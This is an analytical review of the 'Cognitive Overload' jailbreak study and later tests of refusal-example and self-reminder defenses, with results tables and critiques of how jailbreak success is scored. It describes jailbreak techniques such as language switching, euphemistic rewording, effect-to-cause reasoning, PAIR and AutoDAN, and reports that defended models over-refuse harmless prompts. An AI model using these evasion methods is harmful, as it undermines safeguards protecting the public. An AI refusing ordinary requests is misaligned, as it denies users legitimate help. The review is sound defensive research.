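# Defenses tested in Nan Xu's "Cognitive Overload" study and their limits

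## The study and the two defenses it tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Overload*, described a group of jailbreaks that disguise or complicate the request, reasoning that a model with too much to process will miss the harm in it. They then tested two defenses that need no retraining. One puts a few examples of refusals before the user's message, and the other adds a safety sentence to the model's standing instructions. They concluded that existing defenses "can hardly mitigate" the resulting misuse.

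Developers rarely rely on safety training alone. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a 2026 account of the International AI Safety Report, describes several layers of protection, including training a model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs after release. The two defenses in the study instead change only the text that the model reads. If they work, their appeal is that a company renting someone else's model can use them as easily as the company that built it.

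Xu and colleagues posted the first version of "Cognitive Overload" on 16 November 2023, with a footnote reading "Work in progress", and revised it on 29 February 2024. The paper appeared that June, with the same conclusion about defenses, in the Findings of NAACL 2024, a volume of papers from the North American computational linguistics conference. Nan Xu, the first author, was then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The other five authors worked at the universities of Southern California, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin–Madison, and at UC Davis. Xu and two of them, Chaowei Xiao and Muhao Chen, had also helped write the AutoDAN paper, which came out a month before the first version of this one and described an automated method for producing jailbreaks that read like ordinary prose.

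### The attacks, the prompts and the models

In the study, "cognitive overload" refers to three kinds of jailbreak. A multilingual attack makes the harmful request in a language other than English, or after the conversation has switched languages. A veiled expression replaces the sensitive words in a harmful request with milder ones. An effect-to-cause attack turns the request into a reasoning task in which the model works back from an outcome to its possible causes. None of these attacks requires access to the model's internals.

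The harmful requests came from two collections. AdvBench has 520 instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, threats, discrimination and misinformation. MasterKey has only 55 questions, five for each of 11 scenarios that chatbot providers prohibit, but it covers a broader range, according to the paper.

The figure of 55 MasterKey questions looks wrong. The paper names only nine scenarios, which would make 45 questions, and its percentages fit that total. The MasterKey results without a defense include rates of 26.7%, 53.3% and 88.9%, which are 12, 24 and 40 out of 45. No whole number out of 55 gives any of these rates. With a defense, nearly all the figures fit 42 prompts for veiled expressions and 44 for effect-to-cause attacks. Whatever the reason for these smaller totals, a single reply changes a MasterKey result by more than two percentage points, compared with 0.2 on AdvBench.

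Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that count as answered. A program searches each of the model's replies, machine-translated into English if necessary, for any of 28 phrases. Most are stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but the list also has single words such as "illegal" and "OpenAI". A reply counts as a refusal if it contains any of them and as a successful attack otherwise. Xu and colleagues took the list from Andy Zou and co-authors, who had introduced AdvBench earlier in 2023. Nobody reads the replies to see whether they would help anyone do harm, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut causes errors.

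Xu and colleagues tested eleven models and set each to always choose the most likely next word, so that chance would play little part in the replies. They sorted the models into three groups by their alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers want. The first group had none. The second had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The third had reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of replies steer the training, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies so that developers can correct them.

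| Authors' group | Model | ASR on undisguised AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | Vicuna 7B / 13B | 3.1% / 0.8% |
| No alignment | Guanaco 7B / 13B | 33.3% / 13.8% |
| No alignment | WizardLM 7B / 13B | not in this comparison |
| Supervised fine-tuning | MPT-7B-instruct / MPT-7B-chat | 93.1% / 5.4% |
| Human feedback and red teaming | Llama 2 chat 7B / 13B | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Human feedback and red teaming | ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) | 0.0% |

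The alignment labels poorly predict which models refuse. Vicuna is in the "no alignment" group but refused nearly every undisguised request, presumably because it learned to refuse from the conversations in its fine-tuning data. MPT-7B-instruct is in the middle group and answered 93% of these requests. "Jailbreak" hardly describes an attack on that model, since it has so few refusals to bypass. A defense for it has to produce refusals that the model did not already make, whereas a defense for ChatGPT has to preserve existing refusals when someone rewords the request.

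### In-context defense

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the model itself. Researchers call this in-context learning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, turned it into a defense. The developer first collects some harmful requests, $x_1$ to $x_k$. Next the developer obtains a refusal for each, $y_1$ to $y_k$, for instance by putting the undisguised request to a safety-trained model and keeping its answer. The developer then places these pairs ahead of whatever the user types, so that a query $x$ reaches the model as

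$$[x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x].$$

The resulting input looks like a conversation in which the model has already declined $k$ harmful requests. Each pair of request and refusal is a demonstration, or "shot", so a 2-shot defense has two. The same pairs are used for every query and need not relate to its subject.

It is not obvious that one or two refusals on other subjects should change much. A later revision of the paper by Wei and colleagues gives a theoretical account of why they might. It treats the language model $P$ as a mixture of two components,

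$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S,$$

where $P_H$ produces harmful replies, $P_S$ produces safe ones, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the harmful component, which safety training pushes toward zero. A refusal is much likelier to come from $P_S$ than from $P_H$. Suppose it is likelier by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. Then $k$ refusals in the prompt shift the odds toward the safe component by at least $e^{k\Delta}$, in the way that repeated evidence shifts a belief under Bayes' rule. From this the authors derive how many demonstrations are enough. The expected harmfulness of the reply comes within $\epsilon$ of the safe component's own level once

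$$k\Delta \geq \ln\frac{2}{(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon}.$$

For example, if a model has $\lambda = 0.01$ and the tolerance is $\epsilon = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 3.7. Two demonstrations are then enough if $\Delta$ is at least 1.85, which means that a refusal is a little over six times as likely to come from the safe component as from the harmful one. This is a modest requirement, which suggests why such short prompts could work.

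But the guarantee depends on how the model's safe component, $P_S$, responds to the request. Demonstrations bring the model close to $P_S$, so if $P_S$ would itself answer a disguised request because it doesn't recognize the harm, adding more refusals will not help. The proof also assumes that the earlier conversation never changes how either component replies to a given request. Within the theory, then, demonstrations can only move a model toward caution it already has, not teach it to recognize disguised requests. Real models may be more flexible, so the theorem doesn't prove that the defense fails on these requests, but it gives no reason to expect success either.

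Xu and colleagues took their demonstrations from this earlier work and tested the defense with one and two demonstrations. Vicuna, WizardLM, Guanaco and MPT shared one set, and Llama 2 and ChatGPT shared another. Every demonstration pairs a blunt English request for dangerous or criminal help with a short refusal. None uses another language, a euphemism or a reasoning puzzle, so the demonstrations cover only the kind of request that most of these models already handled well.

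### The defensive instruction

Chatbots usually have a system message, which the developer writes and the model reads before any user query. In the second defense, the developer keeps the default system message and adds one sentence warning the model about the kind of obfuscation to expect.

The paper's example, for multilingual attacks, tells the model to evaluate a request's "legality and ethnicity" (the authors surely meant ethics) by "understanding the actual meaning of user's multi-lingual prompt" before it gives a helpful answer. For this method, Xu and colleagues cite research on instruction tuning and on how irrelevant text distracts language models, neither of which is about jailbreaks.

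Unlike the demonstrations, such a sentence addresses the disguise directly, so the developer needs to know which disguise to expect. A warning about languages has no obvious relevance to an English request that uses mild words. The paper's tables of defense results cover veiled expressions and effect-to-cause attacks, but not the multilingual attacks that the example was written for. Adding an instruction also requires control of the system message, while demonstrations can go into the conversation itself.

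### The analogy with human working memory

Xu and colleagues chose these two defenses by drawing on educational psychology. Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller introduced in the 1980s, is based on the fact that working memory can handle only a few new, interacting pieces of information at once. When a lesson demands more than that, learning suffers, according to *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies*. The researchers proposed that a complicated prompt might overload a language model in a similar way, and looked for counterparts to the remedies that help students.

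One remedy for cognitive overload is to change the task. Students who study worked examples later score higher than students who are given the same problems to solve. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* lists this among the most commonly cited results of cognitive load theory. In-context defense is similar in that it gives the model examples of refusals, much as a teacher gives a novice worked examples.

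The other remedy changes the environment. People often remember more with their eyes closed, and *Reduction of environmental distraction to facilitate cognitive performance* gives one explanation, that watching the surroundings and searching memory compete for the same mental resources. Xu and coauthors compare the defensive instruction to closing one's eyes, but the comparison is weak because the instruction gives the model one more sentence to process, whereas a person with closed eyes takes in less.

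The study took its division into task and environment from *Cognitive-Load Theory*, a review by Paas and van Merriënboer (2020) that also discusses a third place to intervene, the learner. The natural counterpart would be to train the model further, which the study did not try. Treating the model as a student raises another difficulty, because researchers have established the theory's effects mainly for people with little prior knowledge, and *Evidence-based teaching* reports that some of these effects fade or even reverse as expertise grows. We don't know whether ChatGPT is a novice or an expert at spotting harmful requests, and the analogy offers no way to find out.

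The paper also does not measure any "load" inside a model. Its closest measure ranks languages by how much their word order differs from that of English. On Vicuna, MPT, Guanaco and ChatGPT, the multilingual attack succeeded more often as that difference grew. Word order is a property of the languages, however, and the result fits other explanations just as well, such as safety training that contained little text in the more distant languages. The analogy to human cognitive overload explains why the authors picked these defenses, but it is not evidence that models fail for the same reasons people do.

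### Why the authors expected earlier defenses to struggle

Their other argument does not draw on psychology. Much of the work on defenses in 2023 responded to one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a computer search to find a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The strings tend to be gibberish, so a filter can catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Small changes also easily break the strings, so some defenses randomly alter characters or drop parts of the prompt and check whether the model's replies stay consistent.

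Cognitive overload prompts are fluent, and Xu and colleagues point out that small spelling changes do not disable them. This is a good reason to doubt both perplexity filters, which would not flag ordinary sentences, and random alterations, which would leave the request as effective as before. These doubts mostly do not apply to the two defenses in the paper's results, because neither depends on the attack being garbled. A model that has just read two refusals, or a warning to look for the real meaning of a request, could in principle refuse a fluent prompt as readily as a gibberish one.

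## What the defenses did in the experiment

Xu and colleagues tried both defenses on seven of their eleven models. Refusal examples sharply reduced the attack success rate on some models, barely changed it on others and raised it on a few. The defensive instruction rarely helped, and Vicuna and Guanaco answered far more of the veiled requests with it than without it.

The two tables give the AdvBench results in percent, and a lower figure means a better defense. To veil the requests, the authors used the most effective of their three rewording methods, in which another language model finds the most sensitive word and replaces it with a positive or neutral one.

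| Veiled expressions | No defense | 1 example | 2 examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.1 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| ChatGPT | 32.3 | 28.1 | 23.6 | 31.8 |
| MPT-7B-chat | 20.8 | 18.0 | 10.7 | 17.8 |
| MPT-7B-instruct | 94.4 | 62.8 | 14.8 | 94.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.1 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 67.3 |
| Guanaco 7B | 47.9 | 88.8 | 70.9 | 88.0 |
| Average (own calculation) | 38.9 | 37.0 | 24.5 | 48.1 |

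| Effect-to-cause prompts | No defense | 1 example | 2 examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| ChatGPT | 88.3 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 61.7 |
| MPT-7B-chat | 45.2 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 37.4 |
| MPT-7B-instruct | 93.8 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 98.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 50.2 | 51.2 | 35.5 | 74.1 |
| Guanaco 7B | 83.8 | 83.4 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
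| Average (own calculation) | 58.5 | 47.0 | 42.4 | 59.1 |

The last row of each table averages the seven models with equal weight. These averages are not in the paper. With two examples, the average fell by about 14 percentage points on veiled expressions and 16 on effect-to-cause prompts. With the instruction, it rose by 9 points on veiled expressions and barely changed on effect-to-cause prompts.

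Giving the model two examples also lowered the ASR in more cases than the instruction did: 11 of the 14 combinations of model and attack, compared with 6. Some of the changes in ASR were trivial. With the instruction, for instance, Llama 2 13B's ASR rose from 18.1% to 18.3%, a difference of about one reply in 520.

### Which models the examples helped

On effect-to-cause prompts, a single example cut the attack success rate against Llama 2 13B from 43.5% to zero, and two examples cut the rate against ChatGPT from 88.3% to 42.6%. On veiled expressions, two examples cut the rate to below 4% for both sizes of Llama 2, but only from 32.3% to 23.6% for ChatGPT.

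Llama 2 and ChatGPT had the most safety training of the models in the study. On effect-to-cause prompts, two examples reduced their average ASR from 46% to 14%, compared with 68% to 64% for the other four models. The larger drop may have occurred because the examples reinforced caution learned in training, or because the two groups were given different examples. Llama 2 and ChatGPT were given refusals to help with hacking and with explosives, while the other models were given refusals about explosives and identity theft, in different words. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the examples because no model received both sets.

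MPT-7B-instruct is an exception to the pattern. It rarely refused on its own, yet two examples cut its ASR for veiled expressions on AdvBench from 94.4% to 14.8%, the largest drop in either table. Its ASR on effect-to-cause prompts hardly changed. The form of the requests may explain this. A veiled AdvBench request is still a direct instruction to produce something, like the requests in the examples, whereas an effect-to-cause prompt looks quite different. MasterKey's requests are questions, and two examples lowered the model's ASR for veiled expressions on that dataset only from 88.9% to 66.6%. MPT-7B-instruct may have learned to refuse requests that resemble the examples without getting better at recognizing harm.

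This one model accounts for nearly four-fifths of the drop in the average for veiled expressions. Without it, two examples lower the average only from 29.7% to 26.1%.

One example of a refusal raised Guanaco 7B's attack success rate on veiled expressions from 47.9% to 88.8%, and with two examples the rate was still 70.9%. The defensive instruction raised it to 88.0%. It is unclear why reading a refusal would make a model answer more often, and the mixture theory of Wei and colleagues doesn't predict it. A mildly worded request might look harmless after a blunt one, which could explain the effect of the examples but not that of the instruction.

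The two defenses are very different but had nearly the same effect, which suggests that something else changed between the runs with and without a defense, such as the prompt format. The study's public code doesn't show whether this happened, because the instructions in luka-group's *CognitiveOverload* repository cover the attacks but neither defense.

### The MasterKey results as a check

Results on the smaller MasterKey collection mostly match those on AdvBench. On effect-to-cause prompts, adding two examples again cut the attack success rate (ASR) to zero for both Llama 2 models, and it cut ChatGPT's from 84.4% to 27.2%. Guanaco and Vicuna again answered more veiled requests with either defense than without one. Overall, adding two examples lowered the ASR in 9 of 14 cases, while adding the instruction lowered it in 4.

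The benefit nearly disappears on veiled expressions, however. Calculated in the same way as before, the average fell only from 49.5% to 46.6% with two examples, compared with a fall from 58% to 37% on effect-to-cause prompts. One reason is MPT-7B-instruct's smaller improvement. Another is that ChatGPT's ASR on veiled expressions seems to rise slightly with two examples, from 48.9% to 50.0%. If the totals inferred earlier are right, these figures represent 22 of 45 replies and 21 of 42, so the rise comes entirely from the smaller total.

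*MasterKey* supports the figure of 45. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote five questions for each of its ten scenarios, not eleven. Xu and colleagues name nine of those ten, leaving out "creation of inappropriate content", and five questions for each of nine scenarios makes 45.

The inferred totals also suggest that two of Guanaco's entries in the table of MasterKey defenses were swapped. For effect-to-cause prompts, the table gives a rate of 79.5% with no defense and 77.8% with one example. Elsewhere in the paper, the undefended rate is 77.8%, which is 35 out of 45, while 79.5% is 35 out of 44.

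Another weakness of MasterKey as a test of defenses is that, as Deng and colleagues found, OpenAI's chatbots did not enforce restrictions in four of those nine scenarios, including political campaigning and misleading content. ChatGPT therefore answered 31% of the MasterKey questions even when they were not disguised. Two refusals about hacking and explosives are unlikely to stop it from answering questions about campaigning.

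### Why the instruction did so little

The instruction greatly reduced the attack success rate only for ChatGPT on effect-to-cause prompts, from 88.3% to 61.7%. It raised Vicuna's rate from 50.2% to 74.1% on the same prompts and from 38.1% to 67.3% on veiled expressions.

The defense's wording may be partly to blame. In the published paper, Xu and colleagues counter effect-to-cause attacks by telling the model to consider "unsafe components underlying user requests" before "providing helpful and honest answers". This instruction doesn't mention refusing and implies that an answer will follow. A model that follows instructions closely but has little safety training could reasonably take it as a request to think and then help. The example for multilingual attacks in the first version of the paper has the same structure.

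"Cognitive Overload" reports results for only one wording of the defensive instruction per attack, and it doesn't print the wording used against veiled expressions. The results are therefore evidence about those particular wordings. An instruction that told the model to refuse when it found something unsafe might have done better.

### Two wordings of the conclusion

In the section on defenses, Xu and colleagues write that refusal examples help "to a limited" extent and that instructions are "less beneficial for most cases". They use a harsher phrase in the abstract, "can hardly mitigate".

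The milder wording fits the examples better, since they cut one rate from 43.5% to zero and halved ChatGPT's. "Hardly" does fit the instruction, and it fits the examples on Guanaco and Vicuna, except for Vicuna's improvement on effect-to-cause prompts. The abstract's wording also has some merit from the point of view of a company running a chatbot. If ChatGPT still answers 42.6% of disguised harmful requests, the defense has not solved the problem, despite the improvement.

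The paper's history helps explain the mismatch. Xu and colleagues wrote "can hardly mitigate" in the first version, when their table of defense results covered only Vicuna 7B, Guanaco 7B and the two MPT models. Their pessimism was reasonable given those results. They later added Llama 2 and ChatGPT, the models that gained most from the examples. They also softened their original verdict that the instruction did "not benefit safety mitigation for most cases", but they left the abstract's conclusion about defenses unchanged.

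### What counts as a refusal

All these percentages depend on a program that looks for stock phrases. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, already cautioned that deciding whether a reply is a refusal may take human judgment.

Later studies found that phrase matching agrees poorly with human judgments. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, had three experts label 300 pairs of prompts and replies. The phrase list agreed with the experts' majority 56.0% of the time and flagged as successful attacks 64.2% of the replies that the majority considered acceptable. A third of the prompts were harmless, and phrase matching counts any normal answer as a successful attack, so it scored worse than it would have on harmful requests alone. But *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) also found that phrase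 matching overestimates how well jailbreaks work, and that the method's ranking of jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking, at −0.39.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, more recently tested two of the models from the defense test, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, along with a newer model. They ran eight attacks using 50 AdvBench requests. The average ASR was 68.3% by phrase matching and 26.8% when a language model scored how specific and convincing each reply was. One of the attacks repeatedly rephrases the request, which is roughly similar to using veiled expressions. With several attempts per request, it succeeded against Llama 2 66% of the time by phrase matching and never according to the scoring model. The researchers had not checked the scoring model against human judgments, so its figures may be inaccurate too, but a gap this large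 is hard to dismiss.

A defense can change the errors the metric makes, so comparing results with and without the defense can mislead. Every refusal in the examples contains phrases from the metric's list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model that copies these openings is counted as refusing even if it then answers the question. So is a model that warns that something is "illegal", a listed word that appears in some of the examples, and then helps anyway. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which relies on a similar list, acknowledges that such a judge can misread replies that contain a refusal phrase but still comply. This error favors the examples over the instruction, which gives the model no refusal to copy.

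The opposite error could explain some of the rises. If the instruction led Vicuna to refuse in less standard language, or to give vague advice instead of an apology, the program would record a successful attack. The paper prints no replies from the runs with a defense, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

Some of the disguised prompts can also be answered harmlessly. In the paper's example of a veiled expression, "manipulate" becomes "persuade", and persuasion is not clearly a harmful subject. A model asked to work back from an outcome to its causes can list innocent ones. In both cases a helpful reply counts as a jailbreak, so a defense scores better when it makes the model refuse something it could have answered safely.

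In an appendix, Xu and colleagues accept that the metric can exaggerate an attack's success if its phrase list is incomplete, and that some "successful" replies are off topic. They write that a trained classifier or a stronger language model might do better, but that relying on a second model "introduces other issues", so they leave more accurate evaluation to future work.

This position was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, GPT-4's labels matched the experts' 90.3% of the time, and the best judge in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reached 92.3% on one set of human labels. Xu and colleagues also used other models elsewhere in the study to reword requests and translate replies, and they used two models trained on human preferences to score how harmful some of ChatGPT's replies were. The scores were close to those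 of AdvBench's sample harmful answers, which is some evidence that the attacks produce real harm. But those replies all came from multilingual attacks with no defense, and a low score can also mean that a reply is unhelpful.

### Whether zero means safe

A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything. To rule this out, a tester has to run harmless requests with the defense on. Chao and colleagues built this check into their benchmark by pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Xu and colleagues did not report such a test for either defense.

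Xu and colleagues measured over-refusal without a defense, and the result makes Llama 2's attack success rates (ASR) of zero harder to interpret. They asked each model to translate 520 ordinary questions from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, into French. In some versions they inserted a sensitive phrase from AdvBench at the beginning, middle or end of the question. A model should translate the text either way. Llama 2 refused considerably more often than the other models even when the question contained nothing sensitive, and it refused even more often when a phrase was inserted. Xu and colleagues attribute Llama 2's low ASR on multilingual attacks to this excessive caution.

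The test itself has a flaw. The authors translated the replies back into English and searched them for the usual refusal phrases, so a faithful translation of a question containing the word "illegal" would count as a refusal. But this flaw doesn't explain why Llama 2 stood out on the unaltered questions.

Before the defense, Llama 2 13B answered 43.5% of the effect-to-cause prompts. One example may have helped it recognize the harmful ones, or it may have made a model already prone to refusing reject any prompt of that kind. The published figures are consistent with both explanations.

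The zero result also covers only one reply per prompt. Because Xu and colleagues always took the most likely next word, they didn't measure what happens when a user asks again and gets a different answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 undisguised AdvBench requests 100 times, with an ordinary amount of randomness. For half the requests, their scoring model classified at least one reply as harmful.

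### What the experiment left out

The defense results omit the multilingual attacks, which were among the most effective in the study. Scored with the phrase list, ChatGPT answered none of the AdvBench requests in English but 83% to 93% of them in Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada. The results for reworded English don't show whether English refusals would carry over to those languages.

The paper also has no results for the two defenses together, although a developer could easily use both. The researchers tried no more than two examples, even though the second often helped a good deal. The average on veiled expressions was 37.0% with one example and 24.5% with two, with no sign that the benefit had run out. Every example shows a refusal of a plainly worded request, so the researchers didn't test the most obvious improvement, which is to show the model a disguised request and a refusal that explains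 what is wrong with it.

The defense results omit both WizardLM models and the 13B versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, which had answered 87.9% and 97.7% of the veiled requests. These omissions could make the defenses look better or worse than they are. The 13B models had more room to improve, but the defenses backfired on the 7B versions.

Xu and colleagues mention only two issues in their limitations section. They tested a restricted choice of models, which they attribute to the cost of computing and access, and they measured whether a reply contains harmful content but not how good the reply is. Even that overstates what the metric measures, since it detects only the absence of certain phrases.

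Most of these gaps mean that a better version of either defense might have worked, but one suggests that the defenses may be weaker than the results indicate. Xu and colleagues designed their attacks before adding the defenses and did not adapt them afterward. Chao and colleagues note that attacks that ignore the defense give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Someone who knew that a chatbot's prompt began with two refusals could look for wording that gets around them, and might succeed more often than the 42.6% that the study recorded for ChatGPT.

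## Other tests of refusal examples and safety instructions

Other researchers have had better results with both defenses, though rarely against the kinds of attack in Nan Xu's study. In the paper that introduced refusal examples, using two examples almost eliminated one attack on Vicuna but had little effect on another. Safety instructions, the weaker defense in that study by Xu, clearly outperformed refusal examples in a 2026 test on a newer model.

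### How many refusals the theory requires

In the theorem of Wei and colleagues, how many refusals are enough to make a model nearly as safe as its safe component depends mostly on $\Delta$, which reflects how sharply refusals distinguish that component from the harmful one. If the harmful component has a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ and the tolerance is $\epsilon = 0.05$, two refusals are enough at $\Delta = 3$, but it takes eight at $\Delta = 0.5$. Wei and colleagues don't measure $\Delta$ or $\lambda$ for any real model, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide whether two refusals are enough.

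The same argument applies to an attacker who fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The formula changes only in that $\lambda$ replaces $1-\lambda$, so the attacker needs more examples when a model has good safety training. At $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, with the same $\epsilon$, the attacker needs 22 examples and the developer still needs only eight.

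Wei and colleagues' experiments show a similar asymmetry. One or two refusals had large effects, whereas five harmful examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4 to only 1%, and it took 20 to reach 81%. But a developer's two refusals can't fully offset a long list of harmful examples. On Vicuna, they cut the ASR of a one-example attack from 8% to 1%, but that of a ten-example attack only from 87% to 56%.

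The theorem is harder to reconcile with the rises in ASR that Nan Xu's team recorded on Guanaco and Vicuna. Unless some other change between runs caused these rises, one of the theorem's assumptions must be wrong for these models. The obvious candidate is the assumption that earlier conversation never changes how either component answers a request.

### The first experiments with refusal examples

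Wei and colleagues used AdvBench requests to test refusal examples against two attacks that don't need access to the target model's internals. One was a transferred version of GCG, which reuses a gibberish string found on other models. The other was PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request until the target complies. PAIR is more similar to veiled expressions because its prompts are fluent.

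For comparison, the researchers also tested a self-reminder, an instruction in the system message to produce only safe content. It resembles the defensive instruction in Nan Xu's study but doesn't name a particular disguise. These are some of the resulting attack success rates, in percent:

| Attack and model | No defense | Self-reminder | 1 example | 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG, Vicuna 7B | 60 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
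| Transferred GCG, Llama 2 7B | 21 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 59 | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| PAIR, Llama 2 7B | 26 | 25 | 16 | 2 |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The two attacks, one attaching gibberish to a plain request and the other rewording the request, worked about equally well on an undefended Vicuna. With two refusal examples, the first succeeded 4% of the time and the second 48%. In terms of the theory, a possible reason is that Vicuna's safe component would refuse the plain requests despite the gibberish but answer many of the reworded ones.

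The PAIR results are also close to those in "Cognitive Overload", where two refusal examples worked well against veiled expressions on Llama 2 7B but did not help Vicuna at all. The two papers' results largely agree where their tests are most similar, even though the papers reach opposite conclusions about refusal examples.

Wei and colleagues counted successes more reliably than Nan Xu's team did. They checked each reply with a list of refusal phrases and with a language model trained to recognize harmful replies, and a person decided when the two disagreed. A reply that apologized and then complied should therefore not have passed as a refusal, so the improvement probably didn't come only from models copying the apologies in the examples.

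However, the choice of examples may have helped the defense. The researchers drew them from AdvBench, which also supplied the test requests, and the results for MPT-7B-instruct in the previous section suggest that examples work best when they resemble the request.

### Self-reminders on newer models

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the two defenses on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, and found the opposite ranking. They ran nine attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and had a language model judge the replies, with manual checks. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 34.0% with no defense, 20.2% with refusal examples and 6.4% with a self-reminder.

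Refusal examples did worst against some of the more fluent attacks. They lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, which writes jailbreaks in ordinary prose, only from 76% to 66%. They lowered PAIR's rate from 22% to 20%, a difference of one reply. The self-reminder cut AutoDAN's rate to 20% and PAIR's to 6%. Each defense cut the success rate of an attack that puts the request in a cipher from 40% to 0%.

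Self-reminders don't work this well on every model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey led by Feiyue Xu rather than Nan Xu, tested one on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 13 attacks and 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, another standard collection. Their measure is the relative reduction in ASR,

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate without the defense and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it. Averaged over the 13 attacks, the reduction was 91% for Llama 3 and 31% for Mistral (own calculation).

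A relative reduction doesn't show how many attacks still succeed, so the undefended rates matter too. The self-reminder cut PAIR's success rate from 37% to about 8% against Llama 3, but only from 79.5% to about 67.5% against Mistral. For an attack that uses persuasive language, it cut the rate from 39% to 2.5% against Llama 3 but barely changed it against Mistral.

Feiyue Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Mistral's weaker safety training and list a system prompt as its only alignment method. A comparison of two models can't establish this, since they differ in many other ways. But the explanation is consistent with Nan Xu's study, where refusal examples generally helped most on the models with the most safety training. If it is right, both defenses depend mainly on the safety training a model already has, and a developer who picks a model with weak safety training can't make up for it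 in the prompt.

The survey also covers multilingual attacks, which Nan Xu's team left out of their defense results. A self-reminder cut the success rate of one such attack on Llama 3 from 47% to 2.5%. On Mistral, it cut the rate by 78%, from 48% to roughly 11%, the largest reduction for that model among the 13 attacks. A safety instruction might therefore have worked better against the multilingual attacks than against the attacks in the team's published tables.

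### The cost in refused harmless requests

A self-reminder can make a model refuse more harmless prompts. Mia and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B wholly or partly refused 8% of them without a defense and 22% with a self-reminder, or about 35 more prompts. XSTest also has 200 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, and on these the self-reminder lowered the ASR only from 2.5% to 2.0%. If a chatbot's users seldom attempt jailbreaks, a self-reminder would prevent few harmful answers while still causing more refusals of harmless prompts.

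The effect on over-refusal varies by model. On Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller and more recent model, the self-reminder raised over-refusal only from 2.4% to 4.8%. Refusal examples raised it more, to 7.6%, but on Llama 3.1 they slightly lowered it, from 8.0% to 7.2%. Neither defense consistently causes less over-refusal, so a developer has to measure it on each model.

Tests on ordinary tasks don't reveal this problem, because their questions give even a very cautious model no reason to refuse. Wei and colleagues described refusal examples as harmless because scores on standard language tasks hardly changed. Vicuna's average fell from 70.3 to 69.8, and GPT-4's rose from 88.1 to 89.4. Feiyue Xu and colleagues found that self-reminders did little damage to answers in mathematics and logic.

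AI agents plan and use tools as well as answer questions, so a safe final reply may not be enough. Mia and colleagues tried an attack called TRACE that splits a harmful task into steps. The agent gave a harmful final answer 11.5% of the time both with and without a self-reminder. With refusal examples, it did so 15.4% of the time, apparently a difference of only two replies. In all three conditions, around nine in ten of the agent's plans were unsafe.

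### Using both defenses together

Nan Xu's team did not try combining an instruction with refusal examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They compared two styles of instruction. The role style describes the model as a safe assistant that should "refuse harmful requests politely but firmly". Under the task style, the model's job is to answer safely, and it "must refuse any requests that could cause harm". They then added three refusal examples to each.

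The researchers applied six attacks to every AdvBench request. Most leave the request readable and add text around it, such as a persona without rules or an order not to refuse. A judge model decided whether each reply was safe. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, so higher is better.

| Model | No defense | Role | Role + refusals | Task | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
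| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 52.0 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Pangu 7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 |

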